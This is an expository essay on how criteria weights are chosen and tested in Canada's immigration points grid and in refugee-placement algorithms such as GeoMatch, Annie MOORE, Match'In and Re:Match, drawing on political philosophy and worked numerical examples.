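Suppose a ministry is considering dropping its points for siblings, and a faultless study predicts that, of every 10,000 people invited, 300 fewer would have a sibling in the country and the average earnings of the whole group would be 200 dollars a year higher. The extra earnings would total 2 million dollars a year, or about 6,700 dollars for each of the 300 sibling places. Two officials could accept these predictions and still disagree about whether that is too much to give up so that 300 people can live in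 the same country as a brother or sister, because they value family differently.

Evidence does limit the options, because points awarded only to predict an outcome have no purpose if they fail to predict it. But somebody had to choose which outcome to study, and experts disagree about that too.

### Experts who measure success differently

*CBA Consult* (2026), a set of slides from Canada's consultation on its points grid, describes the CRS as a way to select the people "most likely to succeed economically". World Education Services, a non-profit that assesses foreign qualifications, objected to that measure of success in its submission, *Immigration, Refugees, and Citizenship Canada Consultation* (2026). It asks the ministry to count how many newcomers find work that matches their qualifications and how soon, whether they feel that they belong, and what they earn over their working years.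 It suspects that the ministry's analysis undervalues family ties, which may help people settle and stay, and asks the ministry to test all the criteria again with the wider measure. The sibling points could fail that test too.

The C.D. Howe Institute, an economic think tank, recommends almost the opposite emphasis in *Immigration Reform Begins with Simplifying the System*. It wants the grid to use verified Canadian earnings, which it considers a powerful signal of future success. Better data could show which organisation is right about earnings or retention, but not which of the two Canada should care about more.

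Experts can also have their own interests. World Education Services wants a grid that favours people who apply from abroad over those who first come as temporary workers. It gives good reasons, including the harm that insecure status does to workers. But it has assessed qualifications for the ministry's applicants since 2013, and more applicants from abroad would probably mean more foreign degrees to assess. Its argument should still be considered, but this interest is a reason not to let the organisation set the points.

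Practitioners often know things that are missing from the earnings data. Jain Immigration Law reports that at a roundtable on 2 April 2026 the lawyer Ravi Jain warned of misuse by candidates who list a spouse as staying behind, which can earn them more points. An economist could correctly estimate the effect of every spousal trait without noticing this problem.

Experts can help set the weights without choosing the values, under an arrangement like the one many countries have with their central banks. The government sets an inflation target and the bank chooses the interest rate. Canada does something similar with French. The government sets the French-speaking share of admissions, and officials work out how many invitations are needed to reach it. This is harder to do for siblings because the government has never said how many it wants.

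### Disagreement that more argument may not end

In *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher John Rawls (1993) explains why reasonable people go on disagreeing even when they argue in good faith. He calls the causes the burdens of judgement. They include complex evidence, vague concepts and differences in life experience. Another, which applies directly to setting weights, is that people can agree on which considerations are relevant and still disagree about how much each should count.

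Rawls's idea of public justification is that citizens who use state power over one another should be able to justify it with reasons the others could reasonably accept. "My church teaches that siblings belong together" fails this test because people outside the church have no reason to accept it, while "Most people have an interest in living near those who will look after them" could pass. Rawls applied the strict requirement only to constitutional questions and basic justice, which don't include decisions such as giving 15 points for a sibling. But the test is useful for smaller decisions too, particularly when the people who lose out cannot vote.

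Public justification can support points for culture if the interest at stake is stated generally. A critic might object that it favours money. Almost everyone has a use for income, so a government can easily defend points for earnings in terms that all can accept, while the value of a particular rite or dialect is obvious only to those who share it. The best answer is that people who have never heard of the rite can still accept that others have a strong interest in practising their religion, as they do themselves. This argument supports including culture in the score but doesn't help decide how many points it should get.

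Gerald Gaus argues in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that a rule can be publicly justified if everyone has reason to prefer it to having no common rule on the matter, and that several competing rules may meet that standard. Suppose three officials keep the weight for culture at 0.2 but disagree about the weight for family. The first could accept any family weight from 0.1 to 0.4, the second from 0.2 to 0.5 and the third from 0.3 to 0.6. All three could accept anything from 0.3 to 0.4, and Ash gets the place throughout that range, so they can agree on the winner without agreeing on the weight. If the first official were willing to go up to 0.45, the shared range would include weights that favour Cedar, and the officials would need some other way to decide, such as a vote.

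### Four conditions for a fair decision

Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied a similar problem in American health insurance. Insurers had to refuse some expensive treatments, and patients disagreed with them, and with each other, about which ones. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Daniels and Sabin argue that people who cannot agree on principles for rationing may still accept a decision if the procedure is fair. They set four conditions:

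1. **Published reasons.** Anyone can find out what the decision was and the reasons for it.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
3. **Revision.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

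A published points grid does well on the first condition for the numbers, but giving reasons for them is harder. It is much easier to explain why siblings should earn points than why they should earn 15 rather than 25. An agency could meet the condition by publishing the exchange rate it intends between criteria and the alternatives it rejected.

Critics have mostly attacked the second condition. It depends heavily on who counts as fair-minded, and an agency can dismiss an awkward objection by deciding that the person who raised it does not. The condition also rules out very few weights. Earnings, language and family are all relevant to admission, so a grid that gives family 5 per cent and one that gives it 50 per cent could both pass. Daniels and Sabin would accept this, since they wanted to explain when a disputed decision is legitimate, and a legitimate decision can still be a mistake.

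### What a minister may decide

Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that legislation earns respect because it settles on one rule when people need a common rule but disagree about what it should be. Voting gives each person's view equal weight and doesn't require anyone to treat the losers as unreasonable. This is a strong argument for letting a parliament set the weights, but it offers little support for letting a minister set them alone.

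The US Senate's 2013 bill specified the points in its text, so changing a number would have taken another act of Congress. In Canada, Parliament set the purposes and left the ranking to the minister. IRCC's *2022-2023 consultations on enhancing Express Entry through category-based selection* explains that the law requires the minister to consult before creating a new category for invitation rounds. But the minister can change the CRS points by instruction without a consultation, according to Moving2Canada's *Public consultations on Express Entry reforms officially open* (2026). Somewhat oddly, then, the minister had to hold a public process before inviting French speakers in separate rounds but could double or abolish their bonus without one.

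Changing the points quickly helps, for instance, when officials discover that people are buying fake job offers, but it is also hard on candidates. Canada applied its new points for high-wage work only 18 days after announcing them, to people who may have spent years collecting points under the old grid. World Education Services, by contrast, worries that the proposed entry requirements would be too hard to change, because the ministry wanted to put them into regulations, which tend to last for years. The requirements would shut out some people whom the government might want later, such as bilingual workers in shortage occupations who reach only level 5 in both languages.

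### What the 2026 consultation asked

The ministry consulted on the points in 2026. Its public survey, open from 23 April to 24 May, received about 17,500 responses, according to IRCC's *2026 consultations on Express Entry reforms* (2026). Another 1,021 people attended information sessions, 109 took part in roundtables, and the ministry received 42 written submissions. Participants included provinces, employers, Francophone organisations and migrant rights groups.

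Of the survey respondents, 72 per cent hoped to immigrate through Express Entry themselves. IRCC warns that the results do not represent the Canadian population, particular regions or even all the groups it works with. If, hypothetically, 80 per cent of these hopeful immigrants and 40 per cent of the other respondents wanted to keep a criterion, the survey would report 69 per cent support, even though most of the other respondents did not want to keep it.

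IRCC's *2026 online survey on potential Express Entry reforms* (2026) asked which factors should get more points than others, which should get fewer, and which should be removed, and let respondents tick as many boxes as they liked for each question. Even with a perfectly representative sample, these questions could show only which criteria people favoured, not how many points each should be worth. The US Army's wartime surveys of soldiers had the same limitation.

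Singh (2026), an immigration consultant, complains in *Canada's New Express Entry Changes Expose 5 Major Risks* that the ministry went ahead with key proposals even though opinion on them was "deeply divided". But divided opinion alone doesn't justify keeping the old points, because that would also have gone against many respondents.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada published its report on 15 October and announced the new points the next day. It adopted the high-wage points it had proposed in April and left the sibling, spousal and French points as they were. It also stopped requiring a labour market impact assessment, an official check on whether an employer needs a foreign worker, for a job offer to earn points. The report still describes the ministry as considering a series of changes, so it may only have postponed a decision on the family and French points, rather than kept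 them because of what respondents said.

A more basic objection applies to any survey about which other people should be admitted. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others should get. He argued that counting external preferences can let prejudice decide how much some people's interests matter. Citizens who answer a survey on immigrant selection are mostly expressing external preferences, though some of these are generous, and citizens also have personal stakes in wages, schools and the survival of French. But majority support for giving other people's families a low weight does not show that those families matter less, and Canada's old rules on "peculiar customs" may well have been popular too.

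### Do would-be migrants deserve a say?

Most of the people the grid ranks are foreigners who cannot vote for the minister who sets it. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Arash Abizadeh (2008) argues that they are entitled to take part in the decision. He holds that a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through procedures in which they have a voice, and that border controls coerce outsiders with the threat of guards, detention and deportation. He concludes that citizens cannot legitimately settle entry policy on their own and would need institutions shared with foreigners.

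David Miller (2010) replies in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* that Abizadeh confuses coercion with prevention. To coerce people is to force them to do a particular thing. A border prevents people from doing one thing but leaves them free to do many others, so it does not control their lives in a way that would give them a right to democratic participation. Abizadeh answers that a law can coerce even if it leaves many options open, as a ban on one religion would no matter how many others remained legal.

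Abizadeh seems right about the word "coercion", but Miller's distinction may still matter morally. Someone who is turned away by Canada but has a decent job in Lyon has lost much less control over their life than someone subject to all of Canada's laws. The distinction matters less when the applicant has no decent alternative at home. It doesn't apply at all to candidates who already live in Canada on temporary permits, pay its taxes and obey its laws. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* that a democracy may not keep such workers permanently without political rights. Their position matters more under Canada's new points, since only experience in Canada can earn the maximum.

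Even if Abizadeh is right, giving outsiders a say would not settle what the weights should be. Engineers abroad would probably want more points for wages, and people with relatives in Toronto would want more for family. The 2026 survey let both groups give their views, which is more than Miller thinks the state owes them but less than Abizadeh thinks it owes them.

The argument changes when a state decides where to place people it has already let in. If officials require an asylum seeker to live in a particular town, they are telling that person to do one specific thing, which is coercion even by Miller's definition. The asylum seeker therefore has a stronger claim to influence the decision, and their own priorities are an obvious place to start.

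### Match'In: needs and preferences in sixty criteria

Germany distributes asylum seekers among its states by quota. Two thirds of each state's quota depends on its tax revenue and one third on its population. Officials then usually assign people to towns by quota too, and only occasionally consider what a person needs.

Match'In, a pilot project of the universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg with four German states, tried to change the second stage. According to its project summary, asylum seekers give their health, education, languages, work experience and relatives, as well as preferences such as a hobby or a wish to live near nature. Municipalities supply data on housing, jobs and local support. The software then ranks the municipalities by how well each fits the person. The ranking is a proposal, and the state authority makes the placement.

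The asylum seeker supplies the facts and wishes, and the project team decides how the software uses them. The team used migration research and fieldwork to identify the most important criteria. An asylum seeker who badly wants to join a football club can say so, but cannot decide how much leisure counts in general.

FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg's summary of the 2025 results, *“Match’In” Pilot Project*, reports that the system can use about 60 criteria and worked within the states' normal procedures. It also reports that placements became easier to explain and that the project won over some early sceptics. Collecting the data took a long time. The researchers who built the system also assessed it. They mainly argue that because different municipalities suit different people, matching must produce a better fit than a mostly random allocation. This is true of fit as the software measures it, but it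 does not establish that people are happier or find work sooner. That would require comparing outcomes, as in Switzerland's trial.

Match'In's first phase covered only adults travelling alone. From July 2025 to December 2026, the project is extending the method to families in Rhineland-Palatinate, with new criteria such as childcare and health care for children. With families, it is less clear whose choice counts as the affected person's. A father may want the town with the factory and his daughter the one with the secondary school, and a wife may not feel free to disagree in front of her husband. The project acknowledges these power differences, aims to consider as many family members' needs as possible, and has involved families seeking protection in developing the algorithm. An app planned for 2027 in Hesse will let people enter their own data instead of dictating it to a social worker,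 which may help those who would rather not state their wishes aloud.

### Re:Match: households that weight their own preferences

A smaller project, Re:Match, let people set the weights themselves. Between April and September 2023, it moved 78 displaced Ukrainians, in 34 households, from Poland to six German municipalities. According to Smith, Celeste and colleagues (2024, *Re:Match*), participants ranked their preferences for things such as city size, services and housing type, and city staff entered the accommodation they could offer. An algorithm then used each household's own weights to look for the set of matches that was best for the group as a whole.

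Participants had a week to accept or refuse a match. Some withdrew, often because of illness or a family emergency, so the team split the last cohort in two and offered the remaining homes to people on the waiting list. The matches satisfied four of the 16 weighted variables every time, another six at least 75 per cent of the time, and the rest at least half the time.

A year later, 32 adults answered a survey, 68 per cent of those who had moved. Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025) gives the results:

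| After 12 months | Share of the 32 respondents |
|---|---|
| Would recommend the programme | 94% |
| Called joining it a good decision | 88% |
| Thought the matching fair and transparent | 72% |
| Still thought the city a good match | 63% |
| Still lived in the matched city | 91% |

The other three people (9 per cent) had moved 50 to 80 kilometres away because they could not find affordable housing. These are good results for people who had to start again in a new country, but they are weak evidence for the matching method. The 15 or so adults who did not reply may have been less content. If all of them had left, only about 62 per cent would have stayed in their matched city. Some of those who stayed may have had little choice, since Ukrainians on benefits can face restrictions on moving within Germany.

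The survey also had no comparison group of similar people whom the programme had placed without asking them. Berlin Governance Platform notes that 57 per cent of respondents planned to remain in Germany, against 44 per cent in a large survey of Ukrainian refugees. With 32 respondents, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Participants had also volunteered to move to Germany and received housing and help on arrival. More of them were glad they joined (88 per cent) than liked their match (63 per cent), which suggests that other parts of the programme accounted for some of the satisfaction.

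People's priorities can also change after a move. Between six months and a year, respondents came to care more about taking part in the Ukrainian diaspora, although it remained their lowest priority among the activities in the survey. Weights that a household chose before moving may therefore be slightly out of date within a year of the move.

### Why personal weights suit placement better than selection

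A hypothetical placement shows what personal weights can add. An agency has admitted both Ash and Cedar and has one home in a port and one in a hill town. The agency leaves out culture and weights economy and family equally. Ash would put 0.8 on family and 0.2 on economy, and Cedar would do the reverse.

| Placement | Economy | Family | Total with the agency's weights | Total with the household's weights |
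|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash in the port | 90 | 20 | 55 | 34 |
| Ash in the hill town | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cedar in the port | 50 | 40 | 45 | 48 |
| Cedar in the hill town | 20 | 80 | 50 | 32 |

Under its own weights, the agency sends Ash to the port and Cedar to the hill town, because this scores a combined 105, against 95 for the reverse. Using the households' weights instead swaps the placements and gives each household the home it prefers. The agency then does not have to decide whether earnings matter more than family in general.

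Selection offers no such gain, because Ash, Birch and Cedar want the same place. If each could choose the weights for its own score, Ash would put all the weight on economy, Birch on culture and Cedar on family. All three would score 90, which would not help the agency choose between them. Honest weights would be little better, since a household's high regard for family is no reason to give it the place over another household.

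Placement can still lead to conflict. If Ash and Cedar both preferred the port, the algorithm would have to compare their totals, and each could gain by exaggerating how bad the hill town would be. Letting households choose in a random order removes that incentive, because a household gains nothing by lying when it picks from the homes still available. But a household with only a slight preference for a home could then take it before another that desperately wants it.

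A placement also affects people outside the household. Ash may reasonably decide how much a higher wage is worth to Ash, but the tax on that wage and the cost of a school place matter to other people too. A government can let households weigh their own interests and still reserve some weight for the public's, as long as it states how much.

### Who chooses the criteria?

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. Under outcome pluralism, a system produces different answers for people with different values, so people can have a large influence on its results but none on its design. Procedural pluralism also gives the people affected some authority over the categories, the evidence, how the system adds things up, and later changes. The paper is about AI, but the distinction applies equally well to a points grid.

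One of Mushkani's cases shows how the two can separate. A project on AI-generated images of public spaces worked with 30 community organisations for two years. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The project collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to turn them into training data. People preferred the resulting images more often than those from the original model. But many comparisons came out neutral, which can mean that two images are equally good, that the evidence is poor or that people disagree, and a majority vote does not preserve these differences. Mushkani's cases come from companion studies by the same author and illustrate a mechanism without measuring how common it is.

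Re:Match gave participants a good deal of control over outcomes, since two households with the same needs but different priorities could end up in different cities. It gave them less control over the procedure. City staff joined design workshops before recruitment began, while the Ukrainians came in later to fill in a survey that others had written. Match'In lets individuals set less of the weighting but involves families in developing the next version. Canada's survey let candidates comment on every criterion but gave them no power over the criteria.

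Giving everyone authority over every decision would be unworkable. Somebody has to settle the list of criteria before the software can run, and well-organised groups would probably dominate an endless negotiation. Mushkani accepts that a system has to simplify, and considers the simplification legitimate if its scope is limited, its designers document their reasons and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or have it revised.

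Re:Match offers a small example of why the list of criteria matters as much as the weights. Only people willing to travel without pets were eligible. A widow who had brought her dog out of Kharkiv would have had to agree to leave it behind before she could state how much she valued housing relative to German classes.

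## Testing what a set of weights does

An agency can test weights before using them on real applicants, whoever set them. It can vary the weights to see whether the winner changes, measure how much each criterion affects the total scores, and check what happens to benefits that earn no points.

### Varying the weights

The simplest test changes one weight and splits the rest equally between the other two criteria. For Ash, Birch and Cedar, it gives these winners:

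| Weight that changes | Winner as the weight rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Economy | Cedar up to 0.27, Birch up to 0.45, then Ash |
| Culture | Ash up to 0.25, Cedar up to 0.27, then Birch |
| Family | Birch up to 0.36, then Cedar |

Ash wins once the economic weight exceeds 0.45, but an official who varied only the family weight would conclude that Ash can never win. Testing one weight at a time can therefore miss a lot.

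A little algebra covers every combination. Birch beats Cedar when

60w₁ + 90w₂ + 20w₃ > 20w₁ + 50w₂ + 90w₃,

which simplifies to 40(w₁ + w₂) > 70w₃. The weights add up to 1, so w₁ + w₂ is 1 − w₃, and the condition becomes 40 > 110w₃. Birch therefore beats Cedar exactly when family weighs less than 4/11, or 36.4 per cent. The split between economy and culture makes no difference, because Birch leads Cedar by 40 points on both.

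In the same way, Ash beats Birch when 10w₁ + 9w₃ > 7, and beats Cedar when w₁ > 0.3 + 0.2w₃. The possible sets of three weights form a triangle, and these conditions divide it into one region for each household. If every set of weights is equally likely, each household's share of the area is its chance of winning.

| Household | Wins over all weights | Wins if every weight is at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
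| Ash | 26.3% | 16.8% |
| Birch | 39.0% | 50.4% |
| Cedar | 34.7% | 32.8% |

With ten criteria the geometry becomes very hard, so analysts usually sample weights at random instead. To sample three weights, a computer picks two random points on a line of length 1 and uses the lengths of the three pieces. Points at 0.30 and 0.72, for example, give weights of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28, and Birch wins with 61.4 points. The computer repeats this many times and records the share of draws each option wins. The typical error in a share p after n draws is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about half a percentage point at most for 10,000 draws. Drawing three random numbers and dividing each by their sum is simpler, but it produces too many sets of nearly equal weights.

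Birch's 39.0 per cent is not the probability that Birch deserves the place, because the calculation counts a weight of 98 per cent on culture, which hardly anyone would defend, as much as equal weights. Ruling out weights below 0.2 raises Birch's share to half and cuts Ash's by a third. An agency that publishes such shares should therefore say which weights it included and why.

### When the winner changes within a reasonable range

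If the same household wins under every set of weights that reasonable people defend, they don't need to agree on the weights to make that decision. Here, each household wins under some set of weights, even when every weight is at least 0.2. The designer therefore needs to find out which disagreement about the weights changes the winner and refer it to someone with the authority to settle it.

The choice between Birch and Cedar depends on whether family should weigh more than 36.4 per cent, a question few people could answer with any confidence. The question is easier to answer in money. Birch would earn 12,000 euros a year more than Cedar and leads by 40 points on culture. If culture and economy have equal weights, the culture lead is worth another 12,000 euros a year. Cedar should get the place only if its 70-point lead on family is worth more than 24,000 euros a year.

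If the official in charge has no view on that either, the agency should admit that the weights do not settle the choice and use a tie-break it announced beforehand, such as a lottery between the two.

The agency should test the weights on past or invented cases and fix them before it sees the applications. Otherwise, an official could keep adjusting the weights until a favoured applicant wins.

For a large pool, the designer can sort candidates by how much their results depend on the weights. Suppose 5,000 people compete for 1,000 places, and under every defensible set of weights the same 800 get in and the same 3,700 do not. The choice among those sets then affects only the other 500, who compete for the remaining 200 places. The ministry could have its officers read those 500 files more carefully.

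### Stated and effective weight

A criterion can have a large weight and still hardly affect the ranking if applicants' scores on it differ little. Its effective weight, as distinct from the stated weight in the formula, is the share of the variation in total scores that comes from that criterion.

Suppose a score gives equal weights to economy and family, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Economy scores have a standard deviation of 25, and family scores, which are similar for most applicants, have one of 5. For uncorrelated scores the variances add up. Leaving out the common weight, which affects both equally, the variance of the total is

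25² + 5² = 625 + 25 = 650.

Economy accounts for 625 of the 650, or 96 per cent. The agency could truthfully announce that family has half the weight, but in practice it would be selecting people mainly by their earnings. In the exercise on donated lungs, a heavy weight on one-year survival would likewise have changed few patients' places in the ranking.

When the scores are correlated, the variance of the total also includes 2 × r × 25 × 5, where r is the correlation. This part comes from both criteria together, and a common convention is to split it evenly between them.

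| Correlation between economy and family | Variance of the total | Economy's share | Family's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 525 | 107% | −7% |
| 0 | 650 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 775 | 89% | 11% |

The negative share means that people with higher family scores have lower totals on average, even though each family point raises an applicant's total. This can happen if people with close relatives nearby tend to earn less. An agency that only checked whether its successful applicants had strong family ties might wrongly conclude that the family points had no effect.

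Multiplying the family weight by five would make both criteria contribute equally to the variation, but it would also make a family point worth five times as much money, which the agency may never have intended. The gap between the two kinds of weight is a mistake only if applicants' family ties differ and the measure is too crude to show it, for instance because it counts a cousin and a child alike. In that case the agency should improve the measure.

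### A small bonus near a cut-off

Shares of variation describe the whole ranking, but applicants care about whether they clear the cut-off. In a hypothetical pool, scores on everything except siblings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, and one candidate in ten gets 15 extra points for having a sibling in the country. The variance of this bonus is 15² × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 20, against 2,500 for everything else, so the bonus accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

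| Cut-off | Chance without a sibling | Chance with a sibling |
|---|---|---|
| At the average score | 50% | 62% |
| 100 points above the average | 2.3% | 4.5% |

With the high cut-off, the bonus nearly doubles a candidate's chance of selection. Very few people score above that cut-off and many more score just below it, so a small bonus lifts a relatively large number of them above it. This calculation assumes that the cut-off is fixed. If the number of places were fixed instead, the bonus would raise the high cut-off by about two points and the result would be much the same.

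An agency that ranks people should therefore rerun past rounds, leaving out one criterion at a time, and count how many places would have gone to someone else. That count can be large even for a criterion that accounts for a tiny share of the variation in scores, and it can change from round to round as the cut-off moves.

### How GeoMatch and Annie MOORE place refugees

Leaving a benefit out of a scoring system gives it a weight of zero, and that weight needs testing like any other. The best evidence comes from refugee placement, because the two main programs that use predictions to place people, GeoMatch and Annie MOORE, optimize only for employment.

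Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, introduced GeoMatch, which works in three steps:

1. It predicts how likely each refugee is to find work in each place. Every place has its own statistical model, which learns from refugees who went there earlier, using traits such as age, sex, education, language and country of origin.
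2. It combines the predictions for a family's members into one number for each place, because families move together.
3. It assigns families to places so that the average of these numbers is as high as possible, without sending any place more families than it can take.

The separate models matter because the same trait can help more in one place than in another. In Switzerland, for instance, speaking French helps refugees more in the French-speaking cantons.

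Annie MOORE, which the American resettlement agency HIAS has used since 2018, follows steps similar to GeoMatch's but combines the predictions for family members differently. GeoMatch's preferred measure is the chance that at least one member finds work. For two adults with chances p₁ and p₂, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) if their outcomes are independent. Annie MOORE instead adds the members' chances to get the expected number of jobs.

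| Town | First partner's chance | Second partner's chance | At least one job | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Hill town | 35% | 35% | 58% | 0.70 |

The port scores higher on GeoMatch's measure, and the hill town scores higher on Annie MOORE's. GeoMatch's measure makes sense if the aim is for every family to have some income, and Annie MOORE's if the aim is as many jobs as possible. The choice of measure determines how much a second earner's prospects count, although it would not usually be called a weight.

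Like the Swiss software, Annie MOORE also allows for refugees who will arrive later in the year. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, added a method that simulates later arrivals to estimate how many jobs each town's remaining places are worth. If a refugee has a 60 per cent chance of work in a town whose last place is worth 0.2 jobs to others, and a 50 per cent chance in a town with plenty of room, the software recommends the second town, since 0.6 − 0.2 is less than 0.5. In tests on past arrivals, this achieved over 98 per cent of the employment possible with perfect foresight, against about 90 per cent when each group was placed without considering later ones. These figures assume the predicted chances are correct, so they measure how well the software assigns people rather than how many found jobs.

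Both programs take some account of factors other than employment. Annie MOORE checks whether a town has the services a family needs, such as a translator or support for single parents. In the United States, refugees with relatives in the country go to live near them before optimisation starts. But for the remaining refugees, a town where they could make friends or keep up a language has no advantage unless it also improves their chances of finding a job.

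### What happens when the target changes

Two German studies tested what this leaves out by giving similar software a social target instead. Both used a large survey of refugees and assigned them to the 16 federal states, which normally receive refugees under a quota system that is close to random.

In *Location matching on shaky grounds*, Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) rebuilt GeoMatch with German data. They trained the models on 5,112 people who arrived between 2013 and 2015, then placed 777 who arrived between 2016 and 2018. The employment target was finding work within three years. The social target was being more socially active than the median respondent, based on measures such as club memberships, visits, and time spent with Germans and people from other countries.

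Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration?*, simulated arrivals year by year from 2016 to 2021, with 100 runs for each way of placing people. Each simulated refugee found work, or made social contacts, with the probability that a statistical model predicted. Employment included vocational training. The social measure counted contact with Germans and people of other nationalities, but not with people from the refugee's own country, so the simulation did not test whether people could keep up their culture.

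The table gives the relative change from the ordinary quota placement.

| Study | Target | Employment | Social outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasser Ceballos and Kern | Employment | +98% | +14% |
| Strasser Ceballos and Kern | Social activity | +28% | +56% |
| Kappenberger and colleagues | Employment | +4.62% | +1.16% |
| Kappenberger and colleagues | Social contact | −0.15% | +4.81% |

In both studies, each target improved its own outcome much more than the other. Kappenberger and colleagues found that work and social contact are only weakly related in the survey, with a correlation of 0.23, so a place that is good for one is often not especially good for the other. In the first study, changing the target, a decision that officials might regard as technical, sent about 88 per cent of people to a different state.

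The figures also imply how much employment an agency would give up for more social activity. In the first study, switching from the employment target to the social one lowers predicted employment from 31 to about 20 per cent and raises predicted social activity from about 32 to 44 per cent, a trade of roughly 11 percentage points for 12. In the second study the changes are far smaller, about 1.4 points for 1.7, but the ratio is similar. An agency could also compromise by having the software maximise a weighted average of the two predictions.

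### Why one gain is twenty times the other

A gain of 98 per cent would transform refugee policy, while 4.6 per cent would be a modest improvement. Both studies use the same survey, so most of the difference probably comes from their methods.

Kappenberger and colleagues mainly suspect the separate models that GeoMatch's approach requires for each state. The smallest state sample, from Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, had only 177 people. Models trained on so few people produce erratic predictions that differ a lot between states, which makes the apparent gains larger. They used a single model for the whole country, which gives steadier predictions but may miss real differences in how well a place suits a person.

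Random errors in the predictions also inflate the measured gain, a problem called the winner's curse. Suppose a refugee has a 20 per cent chance of work in each of the 16 states, but the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 16 predictions will on average be about 29 per cent. If software picks the state with the highest prediction and then uses that same prediction to measure the result, it will on average report a gain of about 44 per cent when the true gain is zero.

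Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, created artificial refugees and 43 places modelled on the American data, with outcomes arranged so that no placement could raise overall employment. The usual way of judging placement software still gave estimated gains of around 60 per cent, within the 22 to 75 per cent range of published estimates. Testing the models for accuracy did not reveal the problem, because a model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about the few combinations of person and place the software picks.

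The 98 per cent figure is also weak because it compares predicted outcomes with actual ones. Of the people whose data trained the models, 21.4 per cent had found work, against 15.4 per cent of those in the test. A model that predicted the earlier rate for everyone would therefore show a 38 per cent gain even if nobody were moved. For social activity, the same comparison gives 24 per cent. The side gains in the first study, 28 per cent for employment and 14 per cent for social activity, are both smaller than that, so they may not be gains at all. The models may have allowed for some of the difference between the two groups, since the later arrivals had less vocational training, for example. But they were not very good at predicting who would succeed, scoring 0.65 for employment and 0.59 for social activity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

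The smaller estimate avoids the mismatch because it compares one simulated placement with another. But Kappenberger and colleagues used the same models to choose placements and to decide who found work, so the predicted chances were always correct in the simulation. Their estimate is best read as the gain if the pooled model were right, and it could be too low if that model missed real differences between the states.

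### Checking the American estimates

The original American test of GeoMatch used data on 919 refugees who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and could have been placed anywhere in the agency's network. It predicted that GeoMatch would raise their employment rate after 90 days from 34 to 48 per cent. A Swiss test on past data predicted a rise from 15 to 26 per cent. Both tests relied on the method that Bastani and colleagues criticise.

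GeoMatch's developers have since checked the American figure with methods that do not depend on the predictions in the same way. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) examines refugees whom the agency happened to send to the place the software would have chosen. Because the agency placed people almost at random, these refugees can represent everyone the software would have sent there. The analysis gives more weight to people in places the agency seldom used, so that each place counts in proportion to how often the software recommends it.

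Every estimate was positive, ranging from about 2 to 21 percentage points above a base of 34 per cent. Most of the confidence intervals excluded zero, but several did not. For the original placements, one version of the method gave a gain of 14.2 points with an interval from −0.4 to 28.8. The winner's curse therefore does not seem to explain the original result. But the intervals are wide, because few refugees happened to go where GeoMatch would have sent them, so it remains unclear whether the software helps many people or few.

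### Who gains from the employment target

The average chance of finding work can rise while some people's chances fall. Suppose a young man has a 60 per cent chance of work in a city and 30 per cent in a small town, while an older woman has 25 and 15 per cent. Each place has one opening. The software sends the man to the city and the woman to the town, because 60 + 15 is more than 30 + 25. A random draw would have given him an average chance of 45 per cent and her 20 per cent. The software's choice lowers her chance to 15 per cent and widens the gap between them from 25 to 45 percentage points.

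Kappenberger and colleagues found that the employment target concentrated people with good prospects in states with good job markets, where average employment rose up to 60 per cent above the baseline. People with poorer prospects more often went to states with higher unemployment, where average employment fell. The gap between men and women widened, and younger people gained more social contact than older ones. Gaps by region of origin, religion and schooling did not change significantly. The social target also widened the gaps between states, though less.

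Strasser Ceballos and Kern seem to have found the opposite for women, whose relative employment gain was much larger than men's. Predicted employment rose from 5 to 17 per cent for women and from 24 to 41 per cent for men. Men went from being almost five times as likely as women to work to about 2.4 times as likely, so the relative gap narrowed, but the absolute gap grew from 19 to 24 percentage points. An agency should publish the rates themselves, since either the relative or the absolute gap alone could mislead.

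Placements also change the communities people are sent to. In the simulation by Kappenberger and colleagues, people from Western Asia, the largest group, did slightly worse at finding work and slightly better socially when their communities grew with each year's placements. The link between community size and employment comes from survey correlations and may not be causal. Still, an agency that tests its weights on one year's arrivals would miss any effect that builds up over several years.

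### Results from live use

Simulations can show what a target neglects, but measuring how much people gain or lose requires real placements. Strasser Ceballos and Kern reported in 2025 that, of the four main matching tools (GeoMatch, Annie MOORE, Match'In and Re:Match), only Re:Match had published results from its pilot, and those results had no comparison group.

A randomised trial of about 2,000 cases in Switzerland has since provided much stronger evidence, finding that optimised recommendations improved refugees' employment. The winner's curse cannot produce this result, because the trial compares actual rather than predicted outcomes for two similar groups.

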